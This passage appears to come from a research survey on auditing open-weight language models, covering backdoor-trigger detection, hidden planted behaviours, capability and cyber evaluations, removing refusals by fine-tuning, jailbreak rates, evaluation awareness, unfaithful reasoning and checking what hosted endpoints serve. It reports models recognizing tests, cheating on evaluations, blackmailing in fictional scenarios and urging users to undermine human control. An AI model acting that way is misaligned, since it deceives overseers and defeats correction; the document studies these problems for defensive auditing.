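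In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues found a similar gap using sparse autoencoders. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models with harmless planted triggers. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German.

The researchers searched for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They scored each feature by its F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it):

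F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the middle of the 8-billion-weight model, one feature in the attention output had a perfect F1 score. Yet suppressing the selected features there didn't reduce the switching to French, and activating them caused it at most 1% of the time. Suppressing a set of features in the residual stream, however, cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Activating a single residual stream feature without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.

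Near the end of the model, the best feature for French had a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19% (F1 0.32). It seemed to respond to French output regardless of the cause. Suppressing the selected features there did not stop the switch to French.

A feature can therefore be good at detecting a trigger even if suppressing the feature doesn't stop the bad behaviour, so an auditor who sees the behaviour continue may still have found the right trigger. This study was not fully blind either, because Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers and used them to select the features. Autoencoders trained on text without the triggers still learned useful features, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to identify them.

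### How realistic are planted behaviours?

Most planted behaviours come from a short, narrow round of fine-tuning at the end of a model's development, which may make them easier to find than tendencies that emerge gradually over a whole training run. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this about their own models. It also fits the earlier finding by Minder and colleagues that unrelated training text makes the traces of narrow fine-tuning much harder to read.

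The Gaperon triggers are a partial exception, because Gaperon's developers planted them during pretraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports that the parts of the model that process these triggers substantially overlap with those that normally control the output language. A search for separate backdoor machinery could miss a behaviour that reuses ordinary parts of the model. Even so, the developers chose exact phrases and taught the model to respond to them, so the triggers are quite different from a preference that nobody intended.

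Researchers who plant a behaviour usually also have a clean version of the model. Khilar's method requires one, and the matched copy requires at least a clean model that can learn to imitate the suspect model. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues could use public sparse autoencoders made for the original Llama model. An outsider who wants to audit gpt-oss has no base model for comparison. They might make a matched copy from another company's model, but the two companies may have trained their models to handle sensitive questions differently, and these differences could look like hidden behaviours.

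Haselhorst and colleagues ran one of the few tests on behaviour that researchers had not planted. They looked for political censorship in two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Prompts about sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.01 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in Qwen but only 0.85 above in DeepSeek, where none of the relevant groups ranked among the ten most suspicious. The method could show that post-training had changed how Qwen processed these topics, but not whether Alibaba intended to censor them.

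Natural tendencies can be as easy to find as planted ones. The agent in AuditBench easily noticed flattery through ordinary chat, and a developer's accidental preference might be just as obvious. Models without planted behaviours also may not have been trained not to confess. Llama 3.3 70B probably has undesirable habits of its own, but in a blind audit, an agent that reported one of these instead of the planted behaviour would get no credit for a real discovery.

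The detection rate matters most when an audit finds nothing. If a method never raises false alarms and finds 36 of 41 backdoors, a negative result multiplies the odds that a model has such a backdoor by 5/41, or about 0.12. If a method succeeds only 22.2% of the time, a negative result multiplies the odds by about 0.78, so an auditor who started at even odds would still put the chance of a hidden behaviour at 44%. Both calculations assume that a hidden behaviour in the audited model is as easy to find as the planted ones. Outsiders have little evidence about whether this is true of commercial models.

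## Outside evaluations of released models

Unlike researchers who plant a behaviour in a model for auditors to find, evaluators of a real release don't know in advance what there is to find, and they often get no help from the developer. They try to find out what the model can do, which requests it refuses, and whether its behaviour changes when it recognises a test. They can learn much of this from prompts alone. With the weights, they can also run an unchanging copy of the model without the developer's filters, write the beginning of its reply, remove its refusals through further training, and read or change its activations.

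### Checking capability claims

In April 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the weights on cloud processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. CAISI reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the lower scores it found on other tests.

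In DeepSeek's evaluations, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. In CAISI's, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was larger on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language (44% against 60%), and on a partly private test of abstract reasoning (46% against 63%).

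Public test questions may have leaked into V4 Pro's training data, or DeepSeek may have published the results that suited it best. CAISI can't tell these explanations apart from its scores alone, but it chose its tests before seeing any results, which made the list less open to selection. CAISI also ran the weights itself, so it didn't have to send private questions to DeepSeek's servers.

To combine the tests, CAISI gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fitted them so that

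P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then rescaled θ so that an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored about 800 and Opus 4.6 about 1,000. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time.

The eight-month lag is an average over five subjects, and other tests give different figures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared models on cybersecurity alone. On short tasks, V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older. In a long simulated attack on a company's network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models for such work.

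Outsiders have also supported some developers' claims. Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, writes in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai adds that the two models share a base model and all the gains came from post-training. Lineage tests could confirm the shared ancestry, but not that Z.ai did no further pretraining in between.

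### Cyber tests of Kimi

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights. The hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests. The main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* is ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, using 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on about 20 of the flaws.

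The evaluators also used the simulated company network on which UK AISI had tested V4 Pro. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can, but is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The network was also easier to attack than most real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

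Once a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators no longer need the developer to host the model. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a self-hosted copy, which was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is stronger. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares those two models on three new simulated networks with better defences. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and its weights were published in November. UK AISI concludes that the gap of four to seven months it estimated in July has broadly held.

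### Why a capability score is a lower bound

When a model solves a task honestly, the evaluator knows that it can. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, run out of tokens or struggled with unfamiliar tools. A different set-up might have produced a success, so for any set of tasks

true capability ≥ best score with any method tried

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks with a simple prompt and 35% with better tools. It can solve at least 35% of them, and a third method might raise that figure. An evaluator who tries many methods should repeat the best one on new tasks, since its score may be partly luck. UK AISI thinks its own tests probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it didn't look for ways to improve their performance.

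The bound is valid only if the successes are real. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed multistage attacks in Irregular's tests but broke instructions in separate evaluations. An answer obtained by cheating shows some ability, though not necessarily the one the test was meant to measure. Leaked test questions cause a similar problem. Evaluators therefore need to read the records of successful attempts as well as count the attempts.

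A model can score lower because it refuses tasks it has the skill to do. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's cyber tasks, so UK AISI retried the tasks it refused. Models that refuse more firmly need stronger methods, such as fine-tuning, which researchers can do when they have the weights. Fine-tuning can reduce refusals and also give the model practice at the kind of task in the test. A higher score afterward raises the lower bound on the model's capability. If the score hardly changes after a serious effort, the earlier score was probably close to the model's limit.

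Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for misuse and reported the results in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025). The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" capability level in biology and cybersecurity. gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance on the best of them.

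These results helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss, and they are much better evidence about misuse than scores from the unmodified model would have been. But they don't set a firm upper limit on the risk, because someone else might find a better training method, and people can combine the same weights with tools that didn't exist in 2025. The estimate of how much gpt-oss added to the risk also depended on which other open-weight models were available that month. OpenAI was judging its own model, although METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the study.

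### Removing a model's caution

Outsiders can do a cheaper version of this test. Researchers from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University, Imperial College London and five other institutions independently evaluated the safety of Kimi K2.5. One of their testers cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work, according to the automatically written newsletter *Automated draft from LLL*. The altered model kept its core abilities and gave detailed help with requests about weapons.

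The evaluation also tested Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot released it. The model had similar capabilities to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused fewer requests about dangerous materials. It also scored higher for misaligned behaviour, flattery, obedience to harmful system prompts and cooperation with people trying to misuse it. Researchers can measure all of these with prompts alone. Access to the weights made the fine-tuning result possible, and that result matters more for an open-weight model because a malicious user can fine-tune it in the same way.

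The original refusal rate helps predict how the model will respond to people who run it unmodified, including most ordinary users and companies, while the rate after fine-tuning helps predict how it will respond to someone determined to misuse it. A developer's claim that its model refuses dangerous requests could therefore be true of the published weights even if those refusals offer little protection against an attacker.

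In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested (NIST, 2026). However, the tests used only prompts, and NIST warns that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks.

GLM-5.3 offered less resistance even to prompts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but anyone can repeat the GLM tests. Protections outside the model may explain some of Claude's advantage. They affect what an attacker can achieve, but they would make this a poor comparison of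 the models' own caution.

In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's filtered service and on another host that ran the official weights without the filter. The model used its reasoning mode only on Moonshot's service, so any difference in results could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host. An evaluator with the weights can separate these effects by changing one factor at a time.

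### Censorship in different languages

CAISI measured political censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. It asked the model questions in four languages and compared the answers with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The score is the average percentage of these talking points that the answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and it scored very low in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, it was about as heavily censored as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

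Someone who tested the model only in English would have missed most of this, so a claim such as "the model is not politically censored" has to specify a language. The score can't show what caused the difference. Moonshot may have rewarded approved answers to Chinese questions, or the model may have learned them from Chinese text already subject to censorship. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

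CAISI chose its questions in advance, so its score covers only the topics it asked about. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, started without a list of topics and tried to find out which ones a model refuses to discuss. Their method uses prefilling, in which the tester writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. A model that would otherwise refuse to list its forbidden topics may name some when its reply is started this way. The researchers repeated this many times to build a list.

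Rager and colleagues first tried the method on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose safety training data is public, and found 31 of 36 known forbidden topics with 1,000 prompts. This partly answers the objection by Donaghy and colleagues that outsiders may never find preferences in subjects they don't think to examine, because the tester doesn't have to guess the subject. However, the method can find only topics that the model will name. It also looks only for refusals, so it could miss a model that discusses a topic freely but always takes the same side.

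The researchers then used the method on Llama-3.3-70B and two reasoning models made from it by further training, DeepSeek-R1-70B and Perplexity's R1-1776-70B. Llama and the DeepSeek version refused very different topics. Because the DeepSeek version was built on Llama, the differences probably come from DeepSeek's training rather than Meta's original data.

Perplexity trained R1-1776 to remove Chinese censorship, and the model answered freely at full precision. But a quantized copy, with its weights rounded to save memory, again gave refusals that matched the CCP's position. The extra training may have changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid part of its effect. Testing the full-precision model doesn't show how the smaller copies that many people run will behave.

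Prefilling doesn't necessarily require weights, since Rager and colleagues also used it on Claude Haiku through Anthropic's service. But a company can remove the option from a closed service, whereas anyone who has downloaded a model can always write the start of its reply.

### When models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is probably the biggest threat to these findings. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, its results are poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model had remarked too often that it was being tested.

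Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, measured this in several models. It used a version of an Anthropic test with fictional scenarios that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, at nearly 80%.

According to The Next Web, the rate measures how often a model recognized the scenario as a test and adjusted its response. DeepSeek's written reasoning showed that it had recognized the scenarios as fictional tests, but it did not consistently adjust its responses. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning. A low rate is therefore not evidence that a model's test results are trustworthy, and a more capable successor might have a much higher one. The rates also come from unusually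 dramatic scenarios and may not apply to ordinary requests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of 100 tests, or 4%. If it recognized 60 of them as tests and behaved well in all 60, it misbehaved in 4 of the other 40, or 10%. The higher figure may be the better estimate for real use, though the tests it didn't recognize may differ in other ways. Recognition also weakens a result with no failures. By the 3/n rule, 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 1%, but if the model recognized 180 of them, the remaining 120 only put it below 2.5%.

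A test can also overstate how badly a model would behave in real use, because the model may misbehave in a simulation after inferring that nobody will be harmed. In a capability test, a model might deliberately do badly. Its score would still be a lower bound on its capability, but possibly one far below the true level.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured whether models can recognize tests when asked to. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real use, and asked which was which. The AUROC ranged from 76% to 89%, with newer models doing better than older ones from the same company. These scores measure ability, but they don't show how often a model considers the question without prompting or whether the answer affects what it does.

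Some of the models' success may also come from superficial clues. In one experiment, all the judges tended to rate transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as real use and those written by GPT and Gemini models as tests. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the scores, although it should have explained none. Replacing the last few messages didn't remove the effect. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend comparing a model's test transcripts with real transcripts from the same family of models.

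### Looking for recognition in the activations

Evaluators who have a model's weights can study its activations instead of relying only on what it writes. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the activations of six open-weight models, with 7 to 49 billion weights. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study, which differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They subtracted the average activation for the evaluator prompts from the average for the real-user prompts to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along it. A low score means the prompt looks more like a test. They used these scores to compare questions from MASK, a test of honesty, with real conversations. For every model, at least one layer separated the two with an AUROC above 70%. Random directions did not work as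 well. But at several other layers the method did worse than guessing, especially in the OLMo models.

The main objection is that such a probe may detect the format of a prompt instead of its purpose. Questions written for a benchmark tend to be tidy and self-contained, while real users make typing errors, leave things out and refer to earlier messages. A direction that tracked tidiness could separate the two sets even in a model that does not represent being tested. The paired prompts used to find the direction reduce this risk because they differ so little, but the AUROC was measured on two quite different collections of text, so it could still reflect format.

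Results from the OLMo training checkpoints fit both interpretations. The two types of prompt were already separable in the base models, and became more so after training on example conversations. A base model has to distinguish between kinds of documents to predict the next words, so it could easily have learned what benchmark questions look like. That would still matter if the same information later affected the model's behavior.

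Researchers could test the objection by rewriting benchmark questions in the style of real messages, and real messages in the style of a benchmark. A probe that detects format would respond to the style, while a probe that detects recognition should respond to whatever clues the model uses to recognize an evaluation. This is difficult because a convincing rewrite may also remove those clues.

The models' replies rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 replies to MASK questions from each model and used GPT-5.4 to rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each reply showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The probe's scores also predicted poorly which replies contained such comments. The strongest rank correlation was below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than the best correlation from a random direction.

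When Heidari and colleagues steered activations towards the "evaluator" end of the direction, the models' replies included more talk of being tested, and average ratings rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Steering the other way had little visible effect because the replies rarely mentioned tests even without steering. At high strengths, some models produced empty or broken replies.

Evaluators are more interested in the opposite experiment, which makes a test seem real and checks whether the model behaves worse. For example, a model might give harmful replies in 2% of ordinary test runs. If the rate rises to 9% when evaluators steer the model away from recognizing the test, but stays near 2% when they steer it in random directions with similar strength, the model was probably behaving better because it recognized the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which this kind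 of steering changed safety-relevant behaviour.

If the figure doesn't rise, the evaluator can be somewhat more confident in the original result, but they may have used the wrong direction, or the model may store the same information elsewhere. A rise could also occur because the steering directly weakened the model's refusals. Checking the direction's effect on harmful requests unrelated to tests would help rule this out.

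### Whether written reasoning reveals what influenced an answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators often search this text for signs of bad intentions or evaluation awareness. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested how completely this text records a model's reasoning. They studied 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and both gpt-oss models.

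Each of 5,000 test prompts contained a clue to the user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. In one scenario, the clue accompanied a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model had apparently just used. Half of the comparison used plain summaries of the user's views, and the other half used raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to work out those views. Another 100 prompts contained no clue.

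The researchers counted how often answers followed the user's preference, and how often the reasoning in those cases mentioned a decision to do so. The share of hidden influence is then

(share that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those that mention the decision)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and 40% of those mention the decision, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference without mentioning the decision.

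Across the 15 models, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on the type of clue. Every model was less likely to mention its decision when the clue came from a tool, and also when the clue was raw material instead of a summary. The first effect ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. In all 15 models, tools also had more hidden influence than user messages, by 3 to 21 points.

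These comparisons are more reliable than the exact rates, which depend on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which answers followed a preference and which reasoning mentioned it. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found more mentions in every model, although the main pattern was the same. The study can show whether the written reasoning recorded the decision, but not whether it caused the answer.

Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. When Gema and colleagues told models to name the source of all relevant information, the difference in hidden influence between tools and user messages shrank in seven models but grew in four. In the Qwen models, it shrank mostly because hidden influence from user messages increased. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning had little effect. Asking for more reasoning reduced hidden influence in both gpt-oss models but produced no clear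 reduction in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, could partly detect which answers had followed a preference by reading the full transcript, with an AUROC of 71% to 73%. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer raised the AUROC by only 1 or 2 points when the clue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the clue came from a tool. This is worrying for evaluations of AI agents, which get much of their information from tools.

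Claude Haiku 4.5 also checked the reasoning for comments about being tested. In the condition with the clearest clues in user messages, it found them in 14.1% of Kimi K2.6's reasoning, far below the 60% that Neo Research reported for the same model. The two studies used different scenarios and definitions, so neither figure is a general rate for Kimi. Kimi may also have recognized some tests without mentioning them, which a search of its reasoning would miss.

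## Deployment and training records: what weights cannot settle

Claims about a service that runs a model, or about how the developer trained it, require evidence beyond the weights. Outsiders need to know what ran when a particular user asked a question to check the service, and they need records the developer kept at the time to check the training.

### Between the checkpoint and the answer

Besides adding the system prompts, filters and tools described in the first section, a host can change a model's answers by quantizing the weights, limiting how long the model reasons, or adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. A routing system may send some requests to a different copy of the model or to another model. The host can also update any of these without telling users. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026)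 argues that even honest providers can change what they serve under a model's name while believing it is still the same model.

Many companies may host the same open-weight model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that prices for a single model differ by up to thirtyfold on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to such hosts. A host could increase its profit by quietly serving something cheaper. Outsiders can run the published weights themselves and compare the answers with the host's, which they can't do with closed models.

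### Comparing a service with the published weights

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the weights, collects several replies from each, and counts how often two replies have the same character in the same position. The test statistic is

D = (average match within the trusted replies) + (average match within the service's replies) − 2 × (average match between the two groups)

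If both groups come from the same distribution, D should be close to 0. Suppose the trusted copy writes "red car" and "red bus", the service writes "blue car" and "blue bus", and the tester counts matching words instead of characters. The two trusted replies share one word, and so do the service's two replies. Two of the four pairs between the groups share one word and the others share none, so the average is 0.5. So D = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

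With so few replies, a difference like this could easily be luck. To check, the tester can mix the replies together, split them at random into two groups many times, and recalculate D for each split. If fewer than 1% of the random splits give a D at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 1% level.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they made themselves. With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, its median chance of detecting quantized weights or an added watermark was 77.4%. It always detected a swap to a different model, except for some swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about three quarters of the time.

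In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and half precision. Eleven failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

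A failed test shows that a service's answers differ from those of the published weights, but not why. On one task, the answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A swapped model could explain a gap that large. But Perplexity's replies were also less varied than the original's, so a different sampling setting could have caused the gap without any change to the weights.

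A passed test isn't proof either, especially if the host wants to cheat. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from the original Llama 3 70B with replies from a quantized copy. When 20% of the replies came from the quantized copy, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag the original model alone. A host could also recognize well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

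### When an added prompt looks like a different model

A hidden system prompt can make an honest host fail Gao and colleagues' test. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt of five open-weight models, trying a single space, a short sentence and a longer customer-service prompt. The test reported a difference in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt, and the single space was enough for three of the models. Among 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% departed from the model's official chat template, and some of these added hidden system prompts.

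Those ten results are false alarms if the host promises only to run the published weights. If it promises the same answers as the published model, the results are correct, because the added prompt changed the answers.

To test for the weights alone, Wang, Zhao and colleagues offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record which one it picks. Short prompts rarely change this choice. Their test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised one false alarm in the 15 cases above. It accepted seven of nine real endpoints, while Gao and colleagues' test accepted one. The researchers couldn't confirm which verdicts were right, because the hosts don't disclose what they run.

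An even simpler method, from Parikh, is to ask a model everyday questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet", and find which of 94 known models is most likely to have given those answers. With forty answers, the method identifies the right model 92.5% of the time. In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 OpenRouter endpoints for 13 open-weight models, and 92 matched the model they advertised.

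One of the four mismatches was almost certainly a swap. An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers like those of Google's Gemma 4 and, when asked, usually identified itself as Gemma 4. Hosts charge by the token, and models split text into tokens differently, so billing can also help identify a model. For three test messages, the endpoint and Gemma's hosts all charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens, while other Maverick hosts charged for 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and the endpoint disappeared from its listings within a week of Parikh's report.

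The other mismatches show that such results can be hard to interpret. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 gave answers consistent with the genuine model running with reasoning switched off. Parikh could not resolve the remaining two, one of which was Mistral's own service.

The 92 matches in 96 do not show that hosts have become more faithful since 2024, because the two studies used different tests. Gao and colleagues tested whether two sets of answers had the same distribution. Parikh looked for the closest match among known models, a test that a lightly quantized copy would usually pass. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model and found that 22 of the 96 differed. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared 34 pairs of hosts offering the same model and found that in ten pairs the answers differed as much as those of different models usually do. *DiFR* (2025), a study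 of hosts serving Llama 3.1 8B, notes that such gaps can come from heavy quantization or from harmless choices about the chat template.

Resellers of closed models may be less reliable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-5's weights, so testers have to use OpenAI's own service as the reference and trust that it actually runs GPT-5.

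Billing records can also reveal hidden text. Parikh sent a one-line question to Grok 4.7 through OpenRouter, which charged for 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Nearly all of the difference was probably added text, though Parikh could not tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it. But a normal bill doesn't rule out hidden text, because GPT-5 and several related models gave the current date even though the bill covered only the question.

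Testers can check for silent updates by comparing a service's current behavior with its past behavior. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and track the probabilities that the service reports with it. This method can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the provider reports probabilities, and it can't show what the provider changed or whether the original model was the one advertised.

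### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

A developer can also release one checkpoint and report a result from another. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In the announcement, Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", but the weights it released were from a different version.

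LMArena said that Meta had customized the experimental model to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental model tended to write longer replies with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked only 32nd.

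*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private models that Meta tested on the site shortly before the release. Testing many versions and publishing the best score can inflate a result even when every test is fair. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Because Meta had published Maverick's weights, LMArena could measure how the released model performed. But outsiders could not repeat the 1417 result without the experimental checkpoint. Meta could have avoided the problem by releasing that checkpoint or submitting the version it planned to release.

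### Kimi K3 on two hosts

Comparing a developer's service with its published weights can also go wrong if too much changes at once. The previous section mentioned that Agarwal tested Kimi K3 in two set-ups that differed in three ways. The results, from August 2026, were far apart:

| | Moonshot's service | Together's service |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's filter | On | None |
| Reasoning mode | On | Off |
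| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score (MASK) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 70% | 4% |

Agarwal rightly warns against judging the model from either column alone, but then attributes the change in refusals to the filter and the changes in honesty and blackmail to the reasoning mode. The design can't support these attributions. The filter, reasoning mode and host each have two possible settings, which makes eight combinations, and Agarwal tested two of them.

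Moonshot's service returned empty replies to 93.1% of the questions in a biology test, which looks more like a filter than a refusal written by the model. But a reasoning model can also return an empty reply if it uses up its token allowance before it starts to answer. Blocked replies could also have affected the honesty score, because an empty reply contains no lie.

Anyone with enough hardware could test whether reasoning explains the gap by running the published weights with the reasoning mode on and no filter. If the honesty score rose from 0.51 to about 0.94, reasoning would explain most of the gap. If it stayed near 0.51, the filter or something else in Moonshot's service would be the likelier cause. Outsiders can't test the filter itself because Moonshot did not release it with the weights. Moonshot would have to switch it off or disclose which replies the filter had blocked.

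### What hashes and secure hardware can prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. If a developer publishes the hash of the checkpoint it tested, anyone can check whether the released file is identical to it. With a published hash, outsiders could have detected the Maverick mismatch immediately. But a host can publish the correct hash and still run another model, since customers never see the file on its servers.

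Hardware attestation is meant to close this gap. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. The processor hashes the software and weights loaded there and signs the hashes with a key from the manufacturer. A customer can then check the signature and compare the hashes with the published ones.

Cai and colleagues measured how much this slows Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100. The protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at a time, and about 15% fewer when handling one. They consider the slowdown manageable and see persuading hosts to adopt the technology as the bigger obstacle. Customers also have to trust the manufacturer, and someone has to inspect the serving software, because a signed hash doesn't show what the code does.

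Attestation could show which weights and software handled a request, if the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the protected area. It would cover the system prompt, sampling settings and filters only if the processor hashed them too. A host could also attest one machine but send most customers to another, so each customer would have to check their own connection. Attestation would not show whether the model has a backdoor, because the signature would be valid either way.

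Timing also matters for other kinds of proof. In one earlier scheme, the host answers the user, and a verifier then asks it for a value computed from the model's activations. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out that a dishonest host could serve users from a cheaper model and run the advertised model only for the verifier. Under the paper's alternative, the host records the model's internal features for each answer and must publish a hash of that record before it knows which answers the verifier will check. A host could still cheat by running the advertised model in parallel to produce the records, but it would then pay for the computing it was trying to avoid.

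Cryptographic proofs could in principle show, without trusted hardware, that a computation was correct. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights. Newer systems are faster, but Cai and colleagues still describe the overhead for large language models as substantial.

### What training data and checkpoints add

None of these methods shows how a developer trained a model. Researchers who have only the weights can sometimes recover a few training texts or estimate the mixture of training data, but with a fully open release they can look up the data and run experiments on it.

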